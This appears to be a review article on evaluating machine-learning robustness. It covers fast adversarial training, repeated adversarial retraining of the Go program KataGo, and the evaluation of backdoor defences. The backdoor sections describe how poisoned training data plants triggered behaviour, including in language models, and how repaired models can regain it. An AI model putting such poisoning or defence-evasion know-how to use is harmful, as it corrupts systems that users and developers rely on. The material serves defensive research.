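PGD training is slow because every extra attack step requires another gradient computation. Training on the one-step attack behind the panda image is much faster, but Mądry and colleagues noticed in 2017 that networks trained this way could overfit to that attack and have no resistance to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free* (2020) and found a partial remedy.

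A CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step attacks that started from the original image correctly labelled 85.18% of unaltered test images and 0.00% of test images attacked with 50-step PGD. Starting each training attack from a random point within the allowed perturbation range raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%, and also using a slightly larger step raised it to 46.06%. With random starts, doubling the original step size brought it back to 0.00%.

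Their explanation is that the training attacks were too uniform. A single step from the original image changes each pixel value by exactly ε up or down, or not at all, so the network learns to resist only changes of those sizes, and PGD can succeed with changes in between. A random start produces these intermediate changes during training.

Wong and colleagues said their method was as effective as PGD training, but this again depends on the baseline. Their method took 12 minutes and matched Mądry and colleagues' published robust accuracy of 45.80%, which took almost 83 hours of PGD training on the same hardware. When Wong and colleagues gave PGD training the same general speed-ups as their own method, it took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%, 4.6 points more than their method.

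The two kinds of overfitting need different checks:

| | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| The network overfits to | the training images | the training attack |
| It fails against | the same attack on new images | a stronger attack, even on training images |
| Typical speed | over many epochs | within an epoch or a few |
| A suitable check | attack validation images after each epoch | run a multi-step attack on a batch of training images |

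A network can avoid the sudden collapse in robustness seen in one-step adversarial training and still overfit. Rice and colleagues reduced the step size until the collapse no longer occurred, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% at the best checkpoint to 59.8% at the end of training.

### Causes and remedies since 2020

Researchers still disagree about why robust overfitting happens. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experimental work that attributes it to the memorisation of hard training images and to solutions that are very sensitive to small changes in the weights. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews theoretical work showing that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple settings. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), overfitting was severe at the larger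 limits on how much an image could be changed, and much less pronounced at 2/255.

The strongest evidence for a shortage of data comes from generated images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used an image generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set to produce up to 50 million extra images, and reported that this eliminated robust overfitting. Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, and in the largest runs 40,000 of these were generated. Over 1,600 epochs, a network would train on each of the 50 million generated images only 1.3 times on average, which leaves little opportunity to memorise them.

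Remedies developed for small datasets may not help when training includes generated images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that some methods aimed at robust overfitting then gain robustness but lose ordinary accuracy. Generated data also complicates comparisons, because a gain may come from the extra images rather than the training method. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) adds that very large generated sets can blur the boundary between training and test images and so inflate robustness scores.

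A random start only partly solves catastrophic overfitting. In Jia, Zhang and colleagues' *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that it also failed at larger perturbation limits. At ε = 16/255, one-step training with a random start reached 22.24% robust accuracy, against 30.65% for PGD training. They argue that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller on average, because a one-step attack relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which is more accurate over short distances. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation, that the network learns to recognise the one-step attack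 as a kind of trigger pattern.

In one run reported in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. More frequent checkpoints showed that the drop took about 75 batches, during which accuracy on unaltered images kept rising. A three-step attack missed the failure, because accuracy under it rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the network. Pan also moved the weights gradually from a robust version of the network to a collapsed one. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level while 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared, so the loss provided almost no signal for training to reverse the change.

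Pan's remedy keeps a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly than they do. If accuracy on attacked validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value, training resumes from the average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this safeguard, and none of four did with it. Four runs are weak evidence, and Pan calculates that seeing no failures in four is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a threshold of 10 triggered the reset an epoch too late and led to 7.94%. Another run, without the safeguard, lost its robustness on test images while its validation score stayed high, so a failure can go undetected even with a separate validation set if the attack used on it is too weak.

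### The baseline in 2026

Pan and Yao designed their benchmark to remove the differences in settings that Pang and colleagues had documented. It contains 19 alternatives to PGD training that need less computation, all reimplemented in one codebase. On CIFAR-10, all the methods use the same network architecture, train for 100 epochs without extra data, and use 1,000 validation images to choose the checkpoint. Each result is the average of three runs.

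Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 cheaper methods score higher under AutoAttack than plain PGD training, which reaches 44.33%. But PGD training with a running average of the weights reaches 50.49%, and none of the 19 beats that. The best of them, NuAT, scores 50.10% and takes only about 40% of the training time.

The plain PGD baseline may also be weaker than necessary. In 2020, Pang and colleagues reported 48.51% for PGD training, about 4 points higher, with the same type of network and the same limit but a different training schedule. The studies also differ in other settings, so the gap has no single clear cause, but it is larger than the differences between most of the leading methods in the benchmark.

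## Go: nine rounds of retraining against new opponents

PGD training uses one attack procedure throughout, but a real attacker can invent new tactics after seeing the defence. A natural extension is therefore to train a new attacker against each version of the system, then retrain the system on that attacker's tactics. Researchers tried this on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

### KataGo and the cyclic attack

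In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, KataGo also tries out promising moves and checks where they lead. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. By the end of 2023, an estimated 64 visits were enough for KataGo to play better than any human.

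In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Their threat model lets the attacker run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training starts against weak early versions of KataGo and, as the adversary improves, moves on to stronger ones that use more search.

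The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. A new adversary trained against the patched program found a different weakness.

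This was the cyclic attack, in which the adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help.

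### Why Go should favour the defender

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies defences in Go because the game looked like a favourable case. KataGo plays far better than people, and an attacker's only options each turn are to place one stone or pass. Withstanding attacks is also part of playing Go well, whereas image classifiers may lose ordinary accuracy as they gain robustness.

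The cyclic attack is also easy to explain. Even amateurs who know about it can almost always capture the small inner group before the ring falls. A program that beats every professional should be able to learn this defense too.

### Training on hand-made positions

David Wu, KataGo's creator, was the first to try retraining it against the attack. From December 2022, he started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. He later added positions discovered by online players, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues continued training that adversary against the retrained program, and it then won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

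By December 2023 KataGo had received more than three times as much of this training, and Tseng and colleagues attacked it again. The original adversary never won, but fine-tuning it (training the existing network further) raised its win rate to 92%, using 8% of the compute that went into the defended program. Their introduction gives these figures without a visit count, although the win rate depends heavily on search. In their detailed results, one fine-tuned adversary, which still used a ring, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

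A different adversary found the "gift attack", which involves no ring. Its training started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and used 6% of KataGo's training compute. It won 91% of games at 512 visits. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and needs to capture one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, and the delay lets the adversary save a group that should have been dead. One of KataGo's inputs marks moves that this rule forbids, so the network received the relevant information but failed to use it.

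*Positional adversarial training*, the project's page of annotated games, shows a game in which KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, with no bad consequences. The same kind of offer at move 344 revived a large group, and another at move 366 decided the game. The attack becomes much less effective above about 1,000 visits. Pelrine reproduced it against KataGo at one visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

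In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new adversaries to the training data. By May the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0% over 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another adversary, which lures KataGo into building a larger ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

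This last adversary took 293 GPU-days of additional training (one GPU-day is a day of computation on a V100 graphics processor), or 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the KataGo version it beat. Including the training of the earlier adversaries that this adversary started from raises the share to 9%. Pelrine then used the same large-ring strategy to beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, on the third attempt.

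### One round of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had added new attacks as people found them, in a small share of games. Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether a more systematic process could use up the supply of attacks. They started from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic adversary, and ran nine rounds. Each round went as follows:

1. The defender starts from the previous round's defender. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill.
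2. The researchers stop when the defender's win rate against the adversary levels off. They keep the checkpoint with the highest win rate, preferring one whose neighbouring checkpoints also do well.
3. A new adversary starts from the previous one and plays against a frozen copy of the new defender. The defender begins with little search, and its visits usually double whenever the adversary wins 75% of games, or 90% at higher visit counts.
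4. The researchers stop when the adversary wins most games at a chosen visit count or reaches a limit on compute.

The 18% share came from preliminary tests. KataGo learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against an adversary, so the adversary games supply only about 10% of the training data. KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go when self-play supplied 80% of the data or less, and it learned to resist the adversary more slowly when self-play supplied 95% or more.

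The rule for when to stop training an adversary changed as the work required more compute. The first two adversaries reached defenders with 1,024 visits, but the fifth reached only 32 visits, and the sixth and eighth only 16. Over the nine rounds, training defenders to resist known attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training adversaries to find new ones took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

### How the final defender performed

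Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on, although it rarely reached 100%. The final defender also beat all the earlier adversaries. It would therefore have scored excellently on a static suite made up of those opponents.

The ninth adversary, which no defender trained on, won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. To test the defence from a different starting point, Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary from the early version that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, and gave it no access to the intermediate defenders. This "atari" adversary, named after the Go term for stones that the opponent could capture on the next move, found another form of the cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training it took just under 5% of the compute used for the final defender.

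The table gives win rates from Tseng and colleagues. The compute shares include the compute used for the earlier programs that each adversary started from. A dash marks a combination with no figure.

| Defender | Adversary | Adversary's compute as a share of the defender's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no retraining | original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
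| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | fine-tuned cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ninth adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | atari | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | stalling | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The stalling adversary, another new attack on the final defender, starts from the original cyclic adversary and passes on its first few moves. The stalling, atari and gift adversaries normally use 600 visits against the defender's 512, but this extra search isn't the only reason they win. When Tseng and colleagues cut the adversaries to 64 visits, the three still won between 55% and 91% of games, and with no search they won between 13% and 29%.

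The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against their own defenders, so someone who stopped after one of those rounds might have concluded that KataGo was robust. But the ninth adversary beat every defender in the series, even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had probably got stuck refining the first tactic that partly worked. A gradient search on an image classifier can stall in the same way.

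### What retraining achieved

The retraining did make some attacks harder. At 4,096 visits the atari adversary won only 4% of games and the stalling adversary 5%, compared with 97% for the original attack on the original program. The one adversary that did well against the final defender at high visit counts used 7,337 GPU-days of compute in total, 3.3 times as much as the original attack. It had also learned from a series of intermediate defenders that an outsider would not normally have.

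This gain did not appear at low visit counts. The atari adversary won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the original program. The nine rounds would therefore protect someone who runs KataGo with little search much less than someone who uses thousands of visits per move.

It is also unclear how well the defender would hold up at high visit counts if the attacker kept training. The atari adversary's progress had levelled off when training stopped, but the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against much more search. Tseng and colleagues therefore do not treat the 4% as evidence that the defender is safe.

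The defence made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The 2022 version beats the final defender in 66% of games when both use 4,096 visits. That is higher than the ninth adversary's 59%, so a win rate alone can't distinguish an attack from strong play. The ninth adversary counts as an attack because it needed about a third as much training compute as the 2022 version and wins through a trick that an amateur could counter.

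### Changing the network

KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might come from its use of a convolutional network. Such a network processes the board mostly through small neighbourhoods of points, which may make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. The program won two of three games against professionals.

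A fine-tuned cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The researchers trained a convolutional program in the same way, and the adversary fine-tuned against the transformer also beat this program. This is good evidence that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently. It is weaker evidence about how much compute an attack needs. The transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, and the adversary's total was 4.7 times that, mostly because the total includes the original adversary's training. The fine-tuning alone took 409 GPU-days.

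*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result with a network that alternates between the two designs. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, what the paper calls the attack probability was 23.91% for this network and 70.44% for a purely convolutional one. The mixed network seems to judge these positions better. But the games came from an existing adversary, so they are a static test. KataGo's retraining had already reduced that adversary's wins to zero, and later adversaries still beat it.

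### Why the defences did not generalise

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely cause. A program that only plays copies of itself meets opponents with the same strengths and weaknesses, so it can learn a way of judging groups that works in ordinary games but fails badly on rings.

Retraining adds more examples of cyclic attacks to the training data, but not much variety. All nine adversaries in the series used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A person who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat the others, but the defenders had to learn the variants more or less separately.

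Wu gives a similar explanation when he looks back on this research in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The usual rule of thumb for whether a surrounded group will survive does not hold for a group that loops back on itself. People learn the exception from a few examples, but a network has to see many combinations of size, shape and surroundings. Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliably robust to such positions.

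Tseng and colleagues still think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, since a program can learn to counter each known attack with little compute. This would require a much more efficient way of finding new attacks. Another option is to train against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the same program.

In summer 2026, KataGo released transformer networks of its own. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These improvements are in ordinary play, and the earlier transformer experiment gives no reason to assume they extend to cyclic attacks.

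### Attack compute as a measure

Go has no equivalent of the pixel limit ε, so Tseng and colleagues needed another way to define robustness. One of their measures is the least compute that an attacker needs to train a successful adversary. For a required win rate w, it can be written as

C(w) = min over adversaries a of compute(a), where a wins at least a share w of its games

C(w) is a minimum over all ways of training an adversary that uses no more compute per move than the defender. Nobody can try them all, so a successful attack gives only an upper bound. For the final defender at 512 visits, the atari adversary shows that C(81%) is at most 1,401 GPU-days.

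A copy of the defender provides a baseline for this measure. It would win half of its games against the original, so C(50%) can never exceed the compute used to train the defender. An adversary therefore reveals a special weakness only if it does better than this baseline, for example by winning 81% of its games with 5% of the defender's training compute.

The atari adversary's 1,401 GPU-days are 5% of the final defender's 28,296, but most of the defender's compute went into teaching KataGo to play Go in the first place. The nine rounds of retraining took about 4,400 GPU-days, counting the defenders and the eight new adversaries they trained on, and the atari adversary used 32% as much. The 5% figure is relevant to whether a program can beat one trained with far more compute, and the 32% figure to whether another round of retraining is worth the compute.

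A single adversary training run is also a noisy measure of robustness. Fine-tuning the cyclic adversary against the December 2023 version took 1,098 GPU-days. Fine-tuning the larger-ring adversary against the May 2024 version took only 293, even though that version had received more adversarial training. The larger-ring adversary also beat the December version more often at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games compared with the cyclic adversary's 27%. Tseng and colleagues attribute this partly to the cyclic adversary's training schedule and partly to chance, because it had settled on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

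The most informative result is therefore a curve showing how the win rate of newly trained adversaries changes with their compute, at a stated number of visits, alongside the same curve for the program before retraining. A developer would need several training runs with different starting points and settings to draw it reliably. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) illustrates why settings matter in other systems that learn by trial and error. It tests six defences against 432 attackers, each trained with different settings, and compares the strongest 5% of attackers for each defence. These groups overlap very little, so reusing an attacker tuned against one defence on the other five could make them look more robust than they are.

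## Backdoor defences: what 183 papers compared

The attacks on KataGo and on image classifiers began with a finished system, whereas a backdoor attack starts earlier, usually in the training data. The attacker plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In BadNets, an early attack from 2017, the attacker pastes a small fixed pattern onto some training images and labels them all as, say, frogs. A network trained on data that includes these images classifies ordinary photographs normally but classifies any image with the pattern as a frog. The attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that get the attacker's label. Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that get the right label.

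The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, so 500 altered images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 make a rate of 1%. BadNets is a dirty-label attack because it changes labels as well as images, so anyone who checked the data would find cats and lorries labelled as frogs. A clean-label attack alters only images already in the target class, so the labels stay correct and the poison is harder to spot. However, the attacker can alter at most one class, which limits the poison rate to 1% on CIFAR-100 and about 0.1% on ImageNet-1K.

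A poisoning attack can be strong even at a low poison rate. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on language models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The largest model's poison rate was therefore less than one-twentieth of the smallest's.

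### What the papers tested

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers that propose defences against backdoors. They took 181 from nine leading conferences, five on AI and four on security, covering 2018 to 2025. They added Fine-Pruning and STRIP, which appeared elsewhere, because both are among the three defences that other papers most often use as baselines. The review leaves out journals and smaller conferences, so it describes the most prestigious part of the field.

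| Feature of the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | over 73% |
| Tests on ImageNet-1K | about 20% |
| Considers an adaptive attacker | about 58% |
| Provides source code | about 80% |
| Reports running time | about 5% |
| Measures how well the attack is hidden | 9 of 183 |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes each, while ImageNet-1K has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The review describes the 73% of papers as testing on MNIST or CIFAR-10 in its introduction, but as testing only on those two datasets in its conclusion. The introduction's weaker claim fits better with the review's finding that papers most often use three datasets.

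About 67% of the papers from security conferences and 55% of those from AI conferences considered an adaptive attacker. These figures don't measure how good the tests were. Nearly all image-classifier defences had some adaptive test by 2020, but the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues attacked still lost accuracy.

Papers typically compare a new defence with five or six others, but the newest of the five most common baselines is ABL, from 2021. The newest of the five most common attacks is SIG, which other papers date to 2019 but Abad and colleagues date to 2021. They cite four papers that compare their own method with no other defence. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) had already listed missing or limited baselines among the common pitfalls of security research.

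### What the papers left unmeasured

About 65% of the papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences report the attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy. Part of this gap is legitimate, because a tool that only flags suspicious models has no clean accuracy of its own to report. But for a defence that changes the model, the attack success rate means little without clean accuracy.

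Most papers also don't report how their defence affects a model without a backdoor. Newer papers cover this more often, although Abad and colleagues found much of the reporting vague.

Even a low attack success rate may not last. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that a little further training raised the rate again in models that existing methods had repaired. The repairs had therefore suppressed the backdoors without fully removing them.

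### The same defences on three datasets

Abad and colleagues then ran a selection of defences themselves on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using three convolutional networks and one vision transformer. The five attacks were BadNets, Blended (a faint overlay), WaNet (a slight warping of the image), AdvDoor (a small adversarial perturbation as the trigger) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack). They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data where the attack allowed it, and also ran every defence on unpoisoned data. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

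They first measured the attacks without any defence, a step that many papers skip. AdvDoor and Narcissus succeeded less than 6% of the time on MNIST and less than 2% on ImageNet-1K. Any defence would have looked excellent against these two attacks, so the comparisons on those datasets rest on the other three.

On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data, removed the backdoors and kept the model useful. The table compares it with two defences that repair a trained model. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images, then trains the original to focus on the same parts of each image as the copy. I-BAU alternates between searching for changes to images that mislead the network and training the network to ignore them. The figures are averages over attacks and architectures, and the ranges cover poison rates from 0.5%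 to 20%.

| Defence | Dataset | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | CIFAR-100 | 68.3% | 61.8–65.1% | 20.5–33.2% |
| NAD | ImageNet-1K | 0.1% | 0.1% | 42.9–50.0% |
| I-BAU | CIFAR-100 | 39.6% | 38.2–40.2% | 24.6–26.2% |
| I-BAU | ImageNet-1K | 1.2% | 1.0–2.1% | 0.1–4.4% |
| Metasift | CIFAR-100 | 12.6% | 9.1–12.6% | 8.3–68.3% |
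| Metasift | ImageNet-1K | 70.9% | 70.8–71.1% | 0.1–1.4% |

Without a defence or an attack, the four networks average about 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

NAD looks strong on the smaller datasets. On MNIST it kept accuracy above 90% and the attack success rate below about 20%, and Abad and colleagues rate it the best defence overall on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K its accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, and its attack success rate was 50% even on unpoisoned data, where there was no backdoor to trigger. Most likely, each network had collapsed and gave every image the same label. The attack success rate of such a network is 100% if that label is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise.

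I-BAU left accuracy on ImageNet-1K at 1% to 2%, so its low attack success rate there would be misleading if a paper reported it alone. A network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes picks the attacker's label only 0.1% of the time, so a defence can get a near-perfect score on this measure by ruining the network.

The same problem affects a metric that Abad and colleagues introduce to measure how consistent a defence is across datasets. For defence d, tested in E experiments on each dataset in a set D, the mean absolute difference score is

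MADS(d) = average over the E experiments of [ average over datasets in D of |ASR on that dataset − mean ASR over D| ]

A low score is supposed to indicate a good defence. Three defences, I-BAU, Trap and Replace, and PDB, scored close to zero, but Trap and Replace kept only 12% to 15% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB failed on that dataset altogether. Abad and colleagues list PDB among the defences that did not finish within ten hours. They point out these failures, but readers could not have seen them from the score alone.

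Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, which they acknowledge probably understates what several defences can do. NAD's result on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K data supports this, since fine-tuning on clean images should not destroy a network unless the settings are badly wrong for it. Unsuitable settings may also explain Metasift's poor accuracy on CIFAR-100. PGD training similarly looked worse than it was when run without early stopping. The results are good evidence of how a defence performs when someone downloads it and runs it on a new dataset, but much weaker evidence of how it could perform with careful tuning.

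The selection is also narrow, because Abad and colleagues included only defences with public, runnable code and preferred those that were recent and easy to integrate. The paper gives the number of tested defences as 16 in some places and 15 in others, and its main comparisons on CIFAR-100 contain 13. Some averages exclude failed runs, so differences of a few points between defences are unreliable. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half.

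### Testing a defence when there is no backdoor

Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected loss of accuracy from applying a defence is

(1 − p) × loss on a clean model + p × loss on a backdoored model

Papers usually report only how much accuracy a defence loses on a backdoored model, which is the full expected loss only if every model is backdoored (p = 1). If backdoors are rare, the loss on clean models matters much more. In the CIFAR-100 runs by Abad and colleagues, six of the 13 defences left accuracy on unpoisoned data below 60%, compared with about 80% with no defence.

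Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, built on the review's recommendation to run this test. For each backdoored model they trained a twin in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor, and then applied the same defence to both. They tested eight defences on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, repeating the training eleven times. Seven of the defences cost the twin between 0.13 and 5.70 points of accuracy:

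| Defence | Loss on the backdoored model (points) | Loss on the clean twin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

SAU and I-BAU did more damage to clean models than to backdoored ones, so their published results understate the damage for a user whose model is probably clean. The twin lost 33.2 points under the eighth defence, ABL. ABL assumes that some of the training images are poisoned and trains the network to forget the ones it learned fastest. If no images are poisoned, the network forgets good ones. But ABL did no visible damage on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 in the review's experiments, so even this test's results can depend on the set-up.

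Xu and colleagues also found a weak baseline in BackdoorBench, a public toolkit and leaderboard for this field. For three of its sixteen attacks, the settings don't lower the learning rate until epoch 100, when training ends. This leaves the undefended models under-trained, so a defence that fine-tunes them raises their accuracy just by continuing their training. On clean twins trained with the WaNet settings, three such defences appeared to improve accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After Xu and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule, the same defences reduced it by 0.78 points.

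The CGD defence had a published gain of 3.4% over the undefended WaNet model. When Xu and colleagues ran its code on a clean twin, accuracy rose by 2.43 points with the original schedule and fell by 0.41 with the corrected one, so most of the published gain probably did not come from removing a backdoor. The effect on the literature seems limited, since only two of the 48 defence papers they read in full use these models to claim that a defence does not reduce accuracy.

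Overall accuracy can also hide harm to particular classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair of a CIFAR-100 network that cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised clean accuracy by 0.72 points. In each of three runs, however, the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points. With 100 classes of equal size, a 25-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, which small gains elsewhere can easily offset. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the worst of its 100 classes will show some loss by chance, but probably not 25 points.

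### Why old baselines flatter new methods

How far a new defence leads depends on which defence it is compared with. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a small side branch to a network during training to absorb the backdoor, then remove the branch. They compare this method with ten others on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate is 20.81% for Fine-Pruning (2018) and 1.16% for PDB (2024). The new method's rate is close to zero, so it leads Fine-Pruning by about 20 percentage points but PDB by at most 1.16.

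Zhu and colleagues compared their method with both Fine-Pruning and PDB. Compared with Fine-Pruning alone, its gain in security would have looked huge, but its main improvement over PDB, the best rival, is in accuracy and convenience. On data with no poison, their method reaches 90.37% accuracy, against 82.60% for PDB and 91.19% for an undefended network. PDB also needs clean samples amounting to 10% of the training data, while the new method needs none.

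Old baselines remain in use partly because their code still runs. *InstantForget* (2026) planned a comparison with twelve existing defences, but only four, including Fine-Pruning and NAD, completed every test. Of the others, one crashed with an integration error, one ran on only half of the cases and ruined the model's accuracy, and six produced no readable results. Old datasets remain in use for a similar reason. *Checkerboard* (2026), which introduces a new clean-label attack, uses CIFAR-10 as its main benchmark because most existing defences support it.

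### Why more attacks of one kind do not help

Adding an attack makes a test stricter only if the attack succeeds where the others fail. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 existing attacks against 17 defences. The triggers range from visible patches to invisible distortions, but the attacks tend to affect the network in the same way, by making a few neurons respond very strongly to the trigger. FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that reduces unusually large weights, held all 12 to success rates of 24% or less on CIFAR-10.

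FT-SAM does not stop all backdoors, although those results alone could reasonably suggest that it does. Testing it against one attack of a different kind was more informative than testing it against several more patch attacks would have been. Xu, Liu and colleagues designed an attack that spreads the backdoor across many neurons, and 77% to 80% of its attempts still succeeded after FT-SAM. Their attacker controls the whole training process and supplies the finished model, which is a stronger threat model than poisoning a dataset. In *Checkerboard*, an attack that uses correctly labelled images succeeded 94.8% of the time after FT-SAM and 97.6% after ABL.

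A defence's results can depend as much on the dataset as on the attack. FT-SAM cut AdvDoor's success rate to 1.23% on CIFAR-10, but on a 200-class subset of ImageNet the rate after FT-SAM was 98.90%. The poison rate matters too, and a lower rate is not always easier to defend against. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning became unreliable when the attacker poisoned less of the data, because the fine-tuning did not move the backdoor's internal features far enough from where the attack had put them.

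Public test suites rarely keep up with such variations. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that most, including BackdoorBench, stay largely unchanged after release, so a defence tuned to changes in pixels or weights may fail against a backdoor hidden in the network's structure. Yan, Mo and colleagues found the same problem with language models in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. When they varied how the attacker planted the backdoor, detectors with high accuracy on standard benchmarks were not robust to the change.

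## Language models: twelve defences tested again with stronger attacks

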